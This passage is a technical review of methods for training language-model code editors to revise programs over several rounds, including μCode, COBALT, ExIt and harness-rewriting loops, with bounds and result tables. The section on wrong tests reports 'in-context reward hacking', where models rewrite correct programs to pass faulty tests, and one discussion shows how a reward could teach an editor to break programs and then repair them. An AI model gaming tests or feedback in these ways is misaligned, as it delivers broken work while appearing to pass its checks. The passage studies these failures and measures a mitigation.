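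How much a greedy editor loses depends on how much the feedback varies between attempts. COBALT's loop shows the editor one failing public test per round, with the input, the program's output and the expected output. Two programs that fail the same test give the editor nearly the same information, so a greedy editor probably loses little there. It could lose much more in a loop where the program determines what gets measured or printed.

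### μCode's training loop

μCode learns by imitation. The editor first attempts every training problem over several rounds, and the system keeps all the programs and error messages. A second network, the verifier, learns to rank correct programs above incorrect ones, given only the problem and the program. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program that any attempt has produced. The editor then learns to write that program from every state it reached on the problem, whether the prompt contains no earlier attempts or two failed ones. Jain and colleagues ran this cycle twice, fine-tuning from the original model each time.

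This is DAgger with a verifier choosing the target program instead of an expert. It fits the recoverability argument closely, because the target is the same for every history of a given problem. The shared target also means that an editor could match its targets by memorizing one program per problem and ignoring the error messages.

The guarantee for μCode states that after $N$ cycles at least one of the trained editors satisfies

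$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(T(\varepsilon + \gamma_N)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest imitation error the model can achieve, and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret, which measures how much the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ on average over the training cycles. The proof puts the optimal policy's advantages into the performance difference lemma, bounds the size of each by 1, and adds up the imitation error over $T$ rounds. Jain and colleagues contrast this bound with the worst case for unrecoverable tasks, where the loss grows with $T^2\varepsilon$.

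With a single reward for success, though, the loss can't grow with $T^2$ on any task. If a learner goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, the chance that it goes wrong at all is at most $T\varepsilon$. A run can lose at most 1, so the expected loss is also at most $T\varepsilon$. This linear bound follows from how the task is rewarded, so it would hold for chess as well.

The expert in the theorem also always writes a correct program, but the verifier can choose only among programs the editor has written. If the editor never solved a problem, its training target for that problem is a wrong program.

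### μCode's results

Jain and colleagues trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. They tested on 500 other MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval, with three rounds per problem. The main baseline is Multi-STaR, which fine-tunes on the original model's multi-round runs that end in a correct program. Because it selects whole runs by their final program, it is closer to a trajectory objective.

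| Percentage solved | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One program per round* | | | | |
| Original model | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| *Best of five per round* | | | | |
| Original model | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Multi-STaR | 47.9 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 63.2 |
| μCode | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

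The experiments use Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. μCode beats Multi-STaR in six of the eight comparisons and loses the other two, both on HumanEval with the larger model. With one program per round, it also does worse than the untrained model in two of the four cases. A gap of 1.9 points on HumanEval is about three problems, so differences there mean little. The clearest result is μCode's 4.6-point lead on MBPP with the larger model, which is 23 problems out of 500, but the lead shrinks to 0.2 points when the best of five programs is chosen each round.

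I would hesitate to credit even that lead to one-step training, because μCode differs from Multi-STaR in other ways.

μCode uses a verifier to choose its training targets and trains for two cycles. When Jain and colleagues replaced the verifier's choice with a program known to be correct, the smaller model did worse, and they attribute the gains to the verifier. Selecting among candidates at test time matters more than either training choice. With the larger model on MBPP, picking one of the five candidates at random in each round gives 60.5%, while picking one that passes the single public test gives 68.7%. Using the verifier to break ties adds only 0.1 points.

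The smaller model's results are the best sign that the editor uses its feedback. With best-of-five selection, μCode's accuracy kept rising each round, while the original model and Multi-STaR barely improved with the same number of attempts.

### COBALT's saved histories

COBALT replaces imitation with reinforcement learning and uses no verifier. Chen and colleagues started with two reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill 8B, and first trained each to solve competition problems in a single attempt. The resulting reference model then made 16 runs of at most three turns on each of 5,853 problems.

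Many of these runs are useless for training, so a filter keeps only runs with at least one correct program, drops problems that the reference model always solves at once, and keeps up to four varied runs per problem. Cutting each remaining run at every turn produces about 13,000 histories of different lengths for each model, which are used as the starting states.

In training, the editor reads one history and writes 16 versions of the next program. Hidden tests score each version, GRPO compares the 16 scores, and the episode ends. This is one-step training from reached states, as in *Learning to Self-Evolve*. The score is 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. An earlier reward was the share of tests passed, and the models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The reward also includes a small bonus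 for improving on the best program in the history. Subtracting GRPO's group average cancels the old program's score here too, so the bonus only gives a little extra weight to the new program's share of passed tests.

Real editors don't have the property the theory assumes, so Chen and colleagues keep only runs with a correct program, to narrow the gap between an optimal policy and an actual model. They also sorted their 250 development problems by how many of the reference model's 16 runs contained a correct program. In theory, a correct program is one turn away in all of these problems, but where fewer than a quarter of the runs contained one, COBALT raised Qwen3's success rate only from 2.1% to 7.9%. Where between a quarter and half did, the rate rose from 30.1% to 57.4%.

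### A bound on the cost of training on saved histories

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward per round when editor $\pi$ runs the whole loop, and let $J_{\text{step}}(\pi)$ be its average reward when it writes one program from each of the reference model's histories. The two differ only in who wrote the earlier programs. Chen and colleagues prove that an editor trained on $J_{\text{step}}$ can't do much worse on $J$, provided that training keeps it close to the reference model. They assume that the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much their output distributions differ, is at most $\eta$ in every state.

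The proof has four steps:

1. A standard inequality converts the KL limit into a limit on probabilities. For any set of programs, the editor and the reference model assign probabilities that differ by at most $\delta = \sqrt{\eta/2}$.
2. For the reference model itself, $J$ and $J_{\text{step}}$ are equal, because the saved histories are its own.
3. Moving from the reference model to any allowed editor changes $J_{\text{step}}$ by at most $2\delta$, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. It changes $J$ by at most $2T\delta$, since a different program can affect the rewards of up to $T$ rounds.
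4. The two objectives therefore differ by at most $2(T+1)\delta$ for any allowed editor. The editor that is best on $J_{\text{step}}$ can lose at most twice this amount on $J$.

If $\pi_1$ is the best allowed editor on $J$ and $\pi_2$ the best on $J_{\text{step}}$, the result is

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le 4(T+1)\delta = 2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}.$$

But step 3 already places every allowed editor within $2T\delta$ of the reference model on $J$. Any two allowed editors therefore differ by at most $4T\delta$, which is less than the theorem's bound. The guarantee would also hold for the worst allowed editor, so it gives no reason to prefer the one-step objective.

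A more careful argument gives a tighter bound. The histories at round $t$ can differ only if one of the $t-1$ earlier programs differs, which happens with probability at most $(t-1)\delta$. Averaging this over the rounds shows that the two objectives differ by at most $(T-1)\delta/2$, so the loss is at most $(T-1)\delta$. This bound is zero for a single round, as it should be. The same reasoning shows that any two allowed editors differ by at most $(T+1)\delta$.

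Chen and colleagues report a KL loss below 0.0005 throughout training. The table uses that figure for $\eta$.

| Largest possible difference in average reward, in points | 3 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound for the one-step editor | 25 | 57 |
| Any two allowed editors, from the same proof | 19 | 51 |
| Tighter bound for the one-step editor | 3 | 11 |
| Any two allowed editors, tighter version | 6 | 14 |

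For three rounds, the tighter bound is useful. For eight, it rules out little that closeness to the reference model doesn't rule out already.

The theorem does not bound how much better an editor outside the allowed region might be. An editor that had learned to write informative programs first could differ so much from the reference model that the comparison would exclude it. The proof also never uses recoverability, so it would apply equally to a task in which every mistake is permanent.

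The assumptions fit the experiments only loosely. The theorem uses the largest drift over all states, measured over whole programs, while a KL loss in training is normally averaged over tokens. If the loss is averaged that way here, a 1,000-token program could have a total drift of 0.5, and even the tighter bound for three rounds would be 100 points. Because of the filter, the saved histories are also not a fair sample of the reference model's runs, so step 2 holds only approximately.

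### COBALT's results

The main test is LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new competition problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues used 175 problems from January to April 2025 and scored the program at turn 8, counting the first program as turn 0.

| Percentage solved at turn 8 | Original model | Trained on first attempts only | COBALT |
|---|---|---|---|
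| R1-Distill 8B | 22.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 |

COBALT gains 9.0 and 6.2 points over the original models. Part of that comes from general practice at writing programs, which the models in the middle column also had. The gains over those models, 4.0 and 3.8 points, are a better estimate of what practice on saved histories adds. Both gains are much larger than the noise from sampling the models' answers, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary.

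The COBALT models in this table started from the original models but were trained on histories from the reference models. Starting from the reference models instead gave almost the same scores on LiveCodeBench. An editor can evidently learn from another model's failed attempts, at least when the two models are closely related.

COBALT's loop adds each turn to the same history and takes the last program as the final answer, with no rule for selecting among the programs. The results by turn therefore show directly what happens when an editor trained on single steps keeps revising. In the table below, the reference model is Qwen3 8B after training on first attempts, and COBALT's training started from that model.

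| Turn | LiveCodeBench, reference | LiveCodeBench, COBALT | Development set, reference | Development set, COBALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| 8 | 34.6 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |

On LiveCodeBench, the two models start only one point apart, and the first revision widens the gap to four. This suggests that COBALT mostly improved revision, the skill it was designed to train. The training histories covered at most three turns, but accuracy rises over the next five by another 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on the development set. The reference model gains about as much over the same turns, so stability in long runs doesn't depend on COBALT training.

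These runs continue after a program passes all the public tests. The editor then gets a prompt to look for cases that the hidden tests might cover, so it has many chances to break a correct program. The rising averages suggest that it repairs more programs than it breaks.

### Comparison with training over several turns

Chen and colleagues took multi-turn scores for Qwen3 8B from *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead of training a multi-turn model themselves. Wang and colleagues trained over runs of up to four programs. At turn 3, COBALT solved 34.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 30.5% for a multi-turn version of GRPO and 33.1% for VeRPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose.

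The scores for VeRPO and COBALT are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested on problems from May 2023 to April 2025, while COBALT's 175 test problems cover only the last four months of that period. The untrained Qwen3 8B scored 28.1% with four attempts in Wang and colleagues' test and 32.3% at turn 8 in COBALT's. VeRPO improved on its own starting point by 4.9 points, and COBALT by 6.2 with more turns. The training data and response lengths also differ, and Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to the method. In an earlier abstract, under the title *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, they wrote that COBALT outperforms the two baselines, but in the current one they write that it "matches" them.

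An experiment within Wang and colleagues' own set-up provides more direct evidence. VeRPO combines two reward signals. The first scores each program by the tests it passes, with extra weight on tests that the model rarely passes, and gives no credit across turns. The second rewards every program in a run that ends in success, with a slightly larger reward for shorter runs. On LiveCodeBench, the first signal alone reached 31.1%, the second alone 30.6%, and both together 33.1%. The combination also scored highest on the other four benchmarks, beating the first signal alone by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

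This is some evidence that adding a reward for the whole run to immediate rewards helps. The benefit may not come from assigning credit across turns, though, because the two rewards also measure different things. The whole-run reward requires passing every test, while the immediate reward gives credit for partial success, and a stricter target could help even in a loop of one turn.

Chen and colleagues estimate that each training example takes 16.9 seconds on four GPUs for COBALT and 26.7 seconds on eight for VeRPO, or about three times as much GPU time for VeRPO. The estimate leaves out the compute used to collect COBALT's histories. A VeRPO example contains up to four programs per sample instead of one, and its responses can be more than twice as long, so GPU time per program may not differ much. COBALT's more certain advantage is that its programs don't have to wait for one another during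 training.

### When the tests are wrong

An editor that learns to fix any test failure it sees can also follow a wrong test. To measure this, Chen and colleagues took 184 development problems with four public tests each and swapped the expected outputs of two of them, leaving the hidden tests correct. At each turn, the editor saw one test that its program failed, which could be correct or wrong.

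In one problem, a shopper can steal items from a trolley while the cashier is processing others, and the program must find the least the shopper can pay. In one test, every item takes the cashier no time, so the shopper can steal nothing and must pay the full 111. The altered version of this test listed 0 as the correct answer. A model whose program had handled this case correctly rewrote it to let the shopper pay for no items, and the new program printed 0 for every input.

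Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. The model exploits or follows faulty feedback in its prompt at the expense of the real task, without any change to its weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, as measured by the hidden tests, and includes two leading commercial models from 2025.

| Model | Turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
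| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on first attempts | 43.4 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| The same, then COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| The same, then COBALT with some wrong tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

Every model without special training ends with a lower score than on its first attempt. GPT-5 tends to undo its bad edits when a correct test appears, so its score swings up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors accumulate, although it keeps improving when all the tests are correct.

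Ordinary COBALT training makes the drop larger. The trained model loses 5.5 points over eight turns, while the model it started from loses 2.8, so its initial lead over that model shrinks to less than a point. With R1-Distill 8B, the lead disappears. In training, every failing test was correct, so changing the program to satisfy it was always right. Training on whole runs with the same tests would teach the same habit, so the short horizon isn't an obvious cause.

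Treating the problem takes fairly little compute because the histories are already saved and no model has to generate new ones. Chen and colleagues ran the last program in each history on altered tests, replaced the feedback with the wrong result, and added these histories to the training set. The reward still came from correct hidden tests, so keeping a correct program earned more than changing it to pass a wrong test. With this addition, Qwen3 improved over eight turns despite the wrong tests. R1-Distill maintained its performance for about four turns, then fell below the level of its first attempt.

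The treatment made Qwen3 less responsive to correct tests as well as wrong ones. After seeing a wrong test, it changed its program to pass that test 2.1% of the time, down from 15.4%. It satisfied correct tests 51.5% of the time, down from 65.3%. This second drop came mainly from hard problems, since the rate hardly changed on problems that the model could solve reasonably often. In some of the runs on hard problems, the model dismissed a correct test in its reasoning as probably wrong.

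## Training on the model's own earlier attempts in Exploratory Iteration

COBALT's histories all come from one reference model, so they stay the same while the editor changes. Exploratory Iteration (ExIt) instead keeps adding the editor's own recent attempts to the set of starting states during training. Jiang and colleagues introduced the method in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, where it beats ordinary GRPO on mathematics, tool use and machine-learning code. In mathematics, the trained model keeps correcting answers for many more rounds than was usual in training. On machine-learning code, however, the whole improvement over GRPO is already present in the first program.

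### How the buffer works

A training example in ExIt is a task plus any work the model has already done on it. Training starts with only the original tasks. The model writes eight responses to each, GRPO updates the weights, and the attempts go into a buffer, where they can become starting points for new examples. The buffer in the math runs holds up to 512 entries.

ExIt prioritizes entries whose eight responses had the highest reward variance. If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half are correct, 0.11 when one in eight is correct, and zero when all or none are. Under GRPO, entries with zero variance would provide no learning signal. Prioritizing high variance also makes the training tasks harder over time. In mathematics, the sampled problems had increasingly long reference solutions, and in tool use, the starting points moved later into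 the conversation.

Each episode starts from a chosen entry and ends after the model writes one more response, so this is one-step training from states the model has already reached. The prompt contains the request, the current response, and an instruction to improve that response. For math problems, the prompt doesn't indicate whether the current answer is right. For machine-learning code, it includes the error trace if the program crashed.

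In some steps, called divergence steps, the model instead summarizes its current approach, names a meaningfully different one, and responds using that. The full method also adds a diversity bonus for responses that differ from the others, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together). Both additions counteract the tendency of variance-based sampling to keep returning to the same few tasks. They matter most for machine-learning code, where every original task starts from the same empty script.

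### One problem over three passes

The following made-up example shows how single revisions add up to a longer history.

| Pass | Starting point | Correct responses out of 8 | Variance | Attempt used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem alone | 3 | 0.23 | Wrong answer A |
| 2 | The problem and A | 1 | 0.11 | Wrong answer B |
| 3 | The problem and B | 4 | 0.25 | – |

Each pass adds only one response per sample, but by the third pass the model is revising an answer that has already been revised once. The three passes take 24 responses. Eight separate loops of three responses would also take 24, but would lack the shared starting points that GRPO needs. The passes may also be far apart in training, so an older version of the model may have written A.

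Even as the history gets longer, ExIt never rewards the model for an earlier attempt that led to a successful revision. B was wrong, so the second pass made answers like it less likely. Half of the revisions that started from B then succeeded, compared with one in eight from A, which suggests that B contained something useful.

### A reward with no penalty for failure

In mathematics and tool use, a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so keeping a correct answer is worth as much as repairing a wrong one. Machine-learning programs have scores between 0 and 1, and there an ordinary revision earns

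$$\frac{\max(0,\, d_t)}{1 - R(c_{t-1})},$$

where $R(c_{t-1})$ is the score before the revision and $d_t$ is the improvement. The fraction measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the revision covers. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.43, and any revision that lowers the score earns 0.

The division doesn't change which revision is best, since all revisions in a GRPO group start from the same score. Clipping at zero has a larger effect. Near the limit of the model's ability, most real edits make a program worse. Without clipping, returning the program unchanged would earn more than the average edit, and training would teach the model to copy. With clipping, a copy and a failed edit both earn 0, so an edit never earns less than a copy. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem by giving a negative reward to any program that repeats an earlier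 one.

Clipped rewards no longer telescope. Suppose a loop's score alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. The plain differences, −0.3 and +0.3, cancel. The clipped rewards are 0 and 0.43, so over 16 rounds they add up to about 3.4 with no net progress. Going from 0.6 to a perfect score in one revision gives a reward of only 1. If credit passed across rounds, an editor could learn to break programs so that it could repair them, much as the simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles. Discounting helps only if it is steep. In an endless loop, alternating gives a higher discounted return than the single perfect revision whenever the discount factor is above about 0.81.

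One-step training removes this incentive, because an edit that lowers the score to 0.3 earns nothing when the score later rises. It also gives no credit for a deliberate drop that leads to a better program. Divergence steps partly make up for this. Their reward is the new program's own score, so a different approach that scores 0.3 earns 0.3 even if the current program scores 0.6. But the model leaves a good program because the prompt tells it to, and it earns nothing for any later benefit.

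The problem with telescoping also depends on the selection rule. Jiang and colleagues test machine-learning programs with a greedy search, which normally continues from the best program so far. Such a search would discard the attempt that dropped to 0.3, so the loop could never be rewarded for recovering from it. Each round raises the best score by $\max(0, d_t)$, with $d_t$ measured from the previous best, and these increases add up to the total gain. Apart from the division, the clipped reward therefore measures what a revision contributes to a greedy search, while the plain improvement reward does not.

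### Results against GRPO

The math experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the tool-use and coding experiments used models with 7 billion. The coding tasks come from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The table gives scores on test tasks for the first response and the last, which comes after 16 revisions in math and coding, and after four revisions per turn in tool use. Each first-response score is the final score minus the reported gain.

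| Score in percent, first → last | Mathematics | Tool use | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.8 → 17.4 | 60.4 → 60.5 | 1.8 → 4.2 |
| GRPO | 17.6 → 18.7 | 74.0 → 73.5 | 38.9 → 48.0 |
| GRPO with sampling by variance | 17.9 → 18.8 | 74.4 → 75.4 | 41.1 → 53.0 |
| The same, with revision steps | 18.4 → 19.6 | 72.1 → 75.5 | 38.4 → 47.8 |
| The same, with divergence steps | 18.5 → 20.1 | 76.2 → 76.8 | 47.2 → 57.3 |
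| Full ExIt, with diversity bonus | 18.4 → 20.4 | 75.2 → 76.4 | 50.2 → 58.6 |

ExIt ends ahead of GRPO in all three areas, but only part of its lead comes from better revision. In mathematics, ExIt gains 2.0 points by revising and GRPO gains 1.1, a difference that accounts for about half of the final 1.7-point gap. In tool use, better revision accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.9-point gap. On MLE-bench, ExIt gains 8.4 points and GRPO gains 9.1, so GRPO catches up slightly. The smaller gain doesn't mean that ExIt's model is worse at revising, because a better first program leaves less room for improvement, and a greedy search can raise the score just by keeping the best of many attempts.

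On MLE-bench, variety in the training programs seems to have mattered more than practice at revision. Adding revision steps alone gave a final score of 47.8%, about the same as GRPO, while adding divergence steps raised it to 57.3%. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure averages three training runs and some of the runs differed widely. With sampling by variance alone, the standard deviation was 9.7 points.

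The MLE-bench scores are also hard to interpret. The experiments used only six competitions for training and testing combined. Four of them score programs by AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. A script that runs and guesses at random gets an AUC of about 0.5, so much of the rise from the original model's 4.2% may come from fewer scripts crashing.

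GRPO and ExIt both train on single steps and differ mainly in where those steps start. Jiang and colleagues did not compare them with a model trained on full sequences of K revisions. Their results support training on the model's own earlier attempts, but they can't show how much performance is lost when training on each revision ignores later ones.

### Buffers in the search for one solution

Two related systems provide stronger evidence for buffers. Both train a model on the same problem it must solve, within the loop that produces the final solution.

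ThetaEvolve works on open mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It keeps a database of up to 10,000 programs and trains on revisions of them. When Wang and colleagues instead started every revision from the initial program, reinforcement learning did much worse, even worse than using the database without reinforcement learning. A single revision has almost no chance of turning a crude program into one near the record, so a model that always starts over rarely gets the rewards it needs to learn from.

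Some of what the model learned about revising also applied to other problems. After training on circle packing, a small model improved programs for these problems faster than the original model did, without further training.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that a single step per training example is enough, because reusing a stored solution effectively adds another step to its history. They tested the parts of their method on a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The table shows each version's best running time in microseconds. Every version could generate the same number of programs.

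| Training | Starts from stored programs | Always starts over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| To raise the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| To favor the highest rewards | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Training made almost no difference without stored programs. With them, training to raise the average reward barely helped, but training to favor the highest rewards cut the running time by about 40%. That fits a search that needs only one excellent program and can discard the rest. These results come from only one kernel, and further tuning might help the weaker versions.

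Reusing programs lets them develop further, but an early revision still gets no credit for later results. Some later results do affect which programs are chosen as starting points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues rate a stored program by the best result that revising it has produced, rather than by its own score, and add a bonus for programs the search has rarely tried. A program that scores 0.45 but has led to one scoring 0.80 would therefore rank highly.

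### Beyond the training depth

In ExIt's math training, the starting answers had been through fewer than two revisions on average. Even so, the model trained with the full method made more corrections than new mistakes over 16 revisions on every math test set except AIME 2025, and it was still making net progress at the end. No method did well on AIME 2025, a hard competition for a model of this size, so the failure there is little evidence about how the number of revisions matters. Some training examples may also have been through many more revisions than the average.

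Steady progress over 16 rounds doesn't require any special skill with long histories. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, analyze repeated revision with a fix rate $f$ and a break rate $b$, the same model that explains when an EvoScale-style editor improves its patches. If the rates stay constant, accuracy after $t$ revisions is

$$c_t = c^* - (1-f-b)^t\,(c^* - c_0), \qquad c^* = \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

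If each revision fixes 1% of wrong answers and breaks 3.5% of correct ones, the resulting accuracy happens to match ExIt's math scores. At these rates, accuracy rises from 18.4% to 18.7% after two revisions and 20.4% after 16, and it approaches a limit of 22.2%. Most of the gain comes after the average training depth, even though the editor is no better at the sixteenth revision than at the first. The real rates probably change, because the easiest mistakes disappear first. But ExIt's math prompts contain only the problem and the latest answer, so the prompt for the sixteenth revision looks much like the prompt for the second.

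The wording of the prompt may also affect the break rate. An instruction to improve an answer implies that something is wrong with it. Wu and colleagues instead present the earlier solution neutrally and tell the model to solve the problem independently. With this prompt, untrained Qwen3 models gained 5 to 9 points on average across five mathematics competitions, whereas ExIt's original Llama model lost 0.4 points when it revised its answers. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but ExIt may partly teach the model to leave correct answers alone.

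*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger jump in depth. The model works on a problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the rest and starts again from the summary. Reinforcement learning draws on a buffer of saved summaries, with a training budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from the November 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40% with that budget to about 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. The untrained model also benefited from working this way, but less.

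Short summaries keep each round close to the model's training conditions, no matter how many rounds came before. COBALT's editor, whose history kept growing, also continued to improve past its training length, but only for a few turns.

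## Revising agent programs with single revisions or revision sequences

An editor trained only on revising an initial program might do badly when revising its own work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training one editor on single revisions of agent programs and another on sequences in which each revision starts from the result of the last. In question answering, which offers the cleaner comparison, the two editors reached nearly identical scores after ten rounds. On reasoning puzzles, the sequence-trained editor did no better on one set of questions and worse on another. Both kinds of training reward a revision only for its own result, so the experiments don't test the effect of also rewarding it for results in later rounds.

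### Two loops that rewrite harnesses

The editor reads a description of the task, the code of the current harness, and a report on how that harness handled some example questions. It replies with changes to the code. The solver inside the harness stays fixed.

Zhang and colleagues built one loop for Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators grouped into families such as mazes and sudoku. They built another for questions that require facts from several documents.

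| | Reasoning Gym | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3.5-4B as editor and solver | Qwen3-4B as editor, Qwen3-8B as solver |
| Initial harness | Calls the solver once and extracts its answer | Searches twice, summarizes the results, answers from the summaries |
| Preparation before reinforcement learning | 432 example revisions by a 35-billion-parameter model | None |
| Rounds at test time | 5 | 10 |
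| Revisions per round | 1 | 8 |
| Next round starts from | The revision if it scores higher, otherwise the old harness | The best of the eight, even if it scores lower than the old harness |

The question-answering editor trains only on a benchmark called HotpotQA. Its tests also cover MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, two benchmarks it has never seen.

The goal is a high final score on held-out questions, but the reward used in training is

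$$r_i = J(h'_i; Q^{\text{score}}) + v_i,$$

where $h'_i$ is one of eight revisions of the same harness, $J$ is its average score on a set of scoring questions, and $v_i$ is a bonus for code that parses and runs. In Reasoning Gym, the bonus is large enough that a harness earns 0.30 for running on every question and getting them all wrong.

The scoring questions differ from the ones in the report, so the editor gains nothing by copying the reported answers into the code. As before, rewarding the new score with GRPO has the same effect as rewarding the improvement.

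### Sequences with immediate rewards

Zhang and colleagues call their second method "Multistep RL", but each weight update uses the scores of single revisions, not whole loops. In question answering, training uses 32 revision sequences, all of which begin with the initial harness. On each visit to a sequence, the editor writes eight revisions of the sequence's current harness, and GRPO updates the weights using their scores. The best of the eight becomes the starting point for the next visit. Each sequence gets ten visits, for 320 training examples in all. The single-revision method also uses 320 examples, but every one starts from the initial harness.

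A revision in a sequence gets no extra reward when later revisions build on it. The editor would therefore still learn to avoid the earlier example's edit B, whose benefit comes only in the next round. Training would also rarely explore what follows B, because the sequence continues from B only if B is the best of the eight.

In terms of the performance difference lemma, sequence training uses states close to the right ones but still measures advantages over a single round. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether assigning credit across rounds would make longer revision chains more effective.

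In Reasoning Gym, the sequences are less continuous. Zhang and colleagues first train the editor for 9 updates on 62 saved harnesses. They then replace each harness with its best revision, if that revision is an improvement, and train for 15 more updates on 246 harnesses, most of them from earlier loops. They use only harnesses that score at least 0.10 below the best one for the same puzzle family, so training focuses on cases with room to improve, as in *Learning to Self-Evolve*.

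### Reasoning puzzles

After five rounds on 24 puzzle families, the retained harnesses had these average held-out scores. The reformatted questions pose the same kinds of puzzle in a different layout.

| Editor | Standard questions | Reformatted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.593 | 0.498 |
| Supervised examples only | 0.698 | 0.688 |
| Then single revisions | 0.699 | 0.725 |
| Then revision sequences | 0.701 | 0.649 |

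We can't learn much about the two kinds of reinforcement learning from the standard questions, because the supervised editor, which was trained with neither, does as well as the other two after five rounds.

On the reformatted questions, the sequence-trained editor is 0.076 behind and scores below even the supervised editor. On the development questions, which the loop uses for feedback and selection, the gap is half as large, at 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.027. Zhang and colleagues report the development scores by family, and two families account for more than 90% of the gap. One is a puzzle about rot spreading through a grid of oranges, and the other asks for ways to split a string into palindromes.

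On the standard questions, the sequence-trained editor leads by 0.037 on the development scores, but only because of one family, Caesar ciphers, where its harness scored 1.00 and the other editor's scored 0.07. On reformatted Caesar ciphers, both harnesses scored 1.00. Half of the families, including Caesar ciphers, had a single run per editor, so one lucky or unlucky revision could shift the average by nearly 0.04.

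Another problem with the comparison is that the sequence-trained editor had 24 extra updates, because its training continued from the single-revision editor. On a test of 19 families with one revision each, the single-revision editor averaged 0.501, and six more updates of the same training raised this to 0.526. The sequence-trained editor scored 0.534, so extra training alone could explain most of its gain.

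Of the single-revision editor's 640 training examples, 200 started from harnesses stronger than the initial one, and all 200 were in two puzzle families. The experiment therefore compares an editor that had some training on improved harnesses with one that had more.

Zhang and colleagues chose 12 of the 24 families partly by earlier results. Six of those 12 had to be families where the single-revision editor had beaten the supervised editor and the supervised editor had beaten the untrained one. This selection probably inflates the gains over the untrained editor. It might also favor the single-revision editor over the sequence-trained one, but the development scores show no consistent sign of that. On the added families, the sequence-trained editor scores higher on standard questions and the single-revision editor scores higher on reformatted ones.

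A separate run avoided the problem of extra training by starting from the supervised editor, as single-revision training does. It used a fixed set of 465 examples from the supervised editor's loops, 155 of them from later rounds. After five rounds, the resulting editor scored 0.615 on the development questions of 12 families, compared with 0.660 for the single-revision editor. The difference of 0.045 has a standard error of 0.048, so there is no evidence of harm or benefit. The two editors gained about the same amount in rounds two to five, where practice on later rounds should have helped most.

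Yet this test is also weak, because examples from later rounds made up 33% of the new training set, and examples with stronger harnesses already made up 31% of the old one.

### Question answering

The training of the two question-answering editors differs only in the source of the harness to revise. Both start from the untrained model and train for 80 updates. After ten rounds, their scores are nearly identical on all three benchmarks, including the two unseen ones.

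The single-revision editor was not trained on any revised harnesses, yet it kept improving its own harnesses for ten rounds. Only about a tenth of the sequence-trained editor's training examples started from the initial harness, but it revised that harness about as well as the single-revision editor did. The table gives the average exact-match score of 80 separate revisions. An answer is an exact match if it agrees with the reference answer apart from details such as capitals and punctuation.

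| | Initial harness | One revision, single-revision editor | One revision, sequence-trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| MuSiQue | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.155 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.250 | 0.309 | 0.275 |

So unfamiliar starting states seem to do little harm here. One likely reason is that later rounds resemble the first. After nine revisions, the harness is still a program of at most 200 lines, and the report still covers six questions. ExIt's math prompts and the short summaries in *Reasoning Cache* also stay similar from round to round. An editor whose input grew with every round might have more need to practice on later rounds.

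These results are also better evidence of stable repeated use than the Reasoning Gym scores, because the Reasoning Gym loop rejects any revision that doesn't raise the development score, so that score can never fall. In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop that trains the editor while searching for the best solution to a single scientific problem. They point out that the best score never falls because the loop keeps the best solution, so this doesn't show that the editor has improved.

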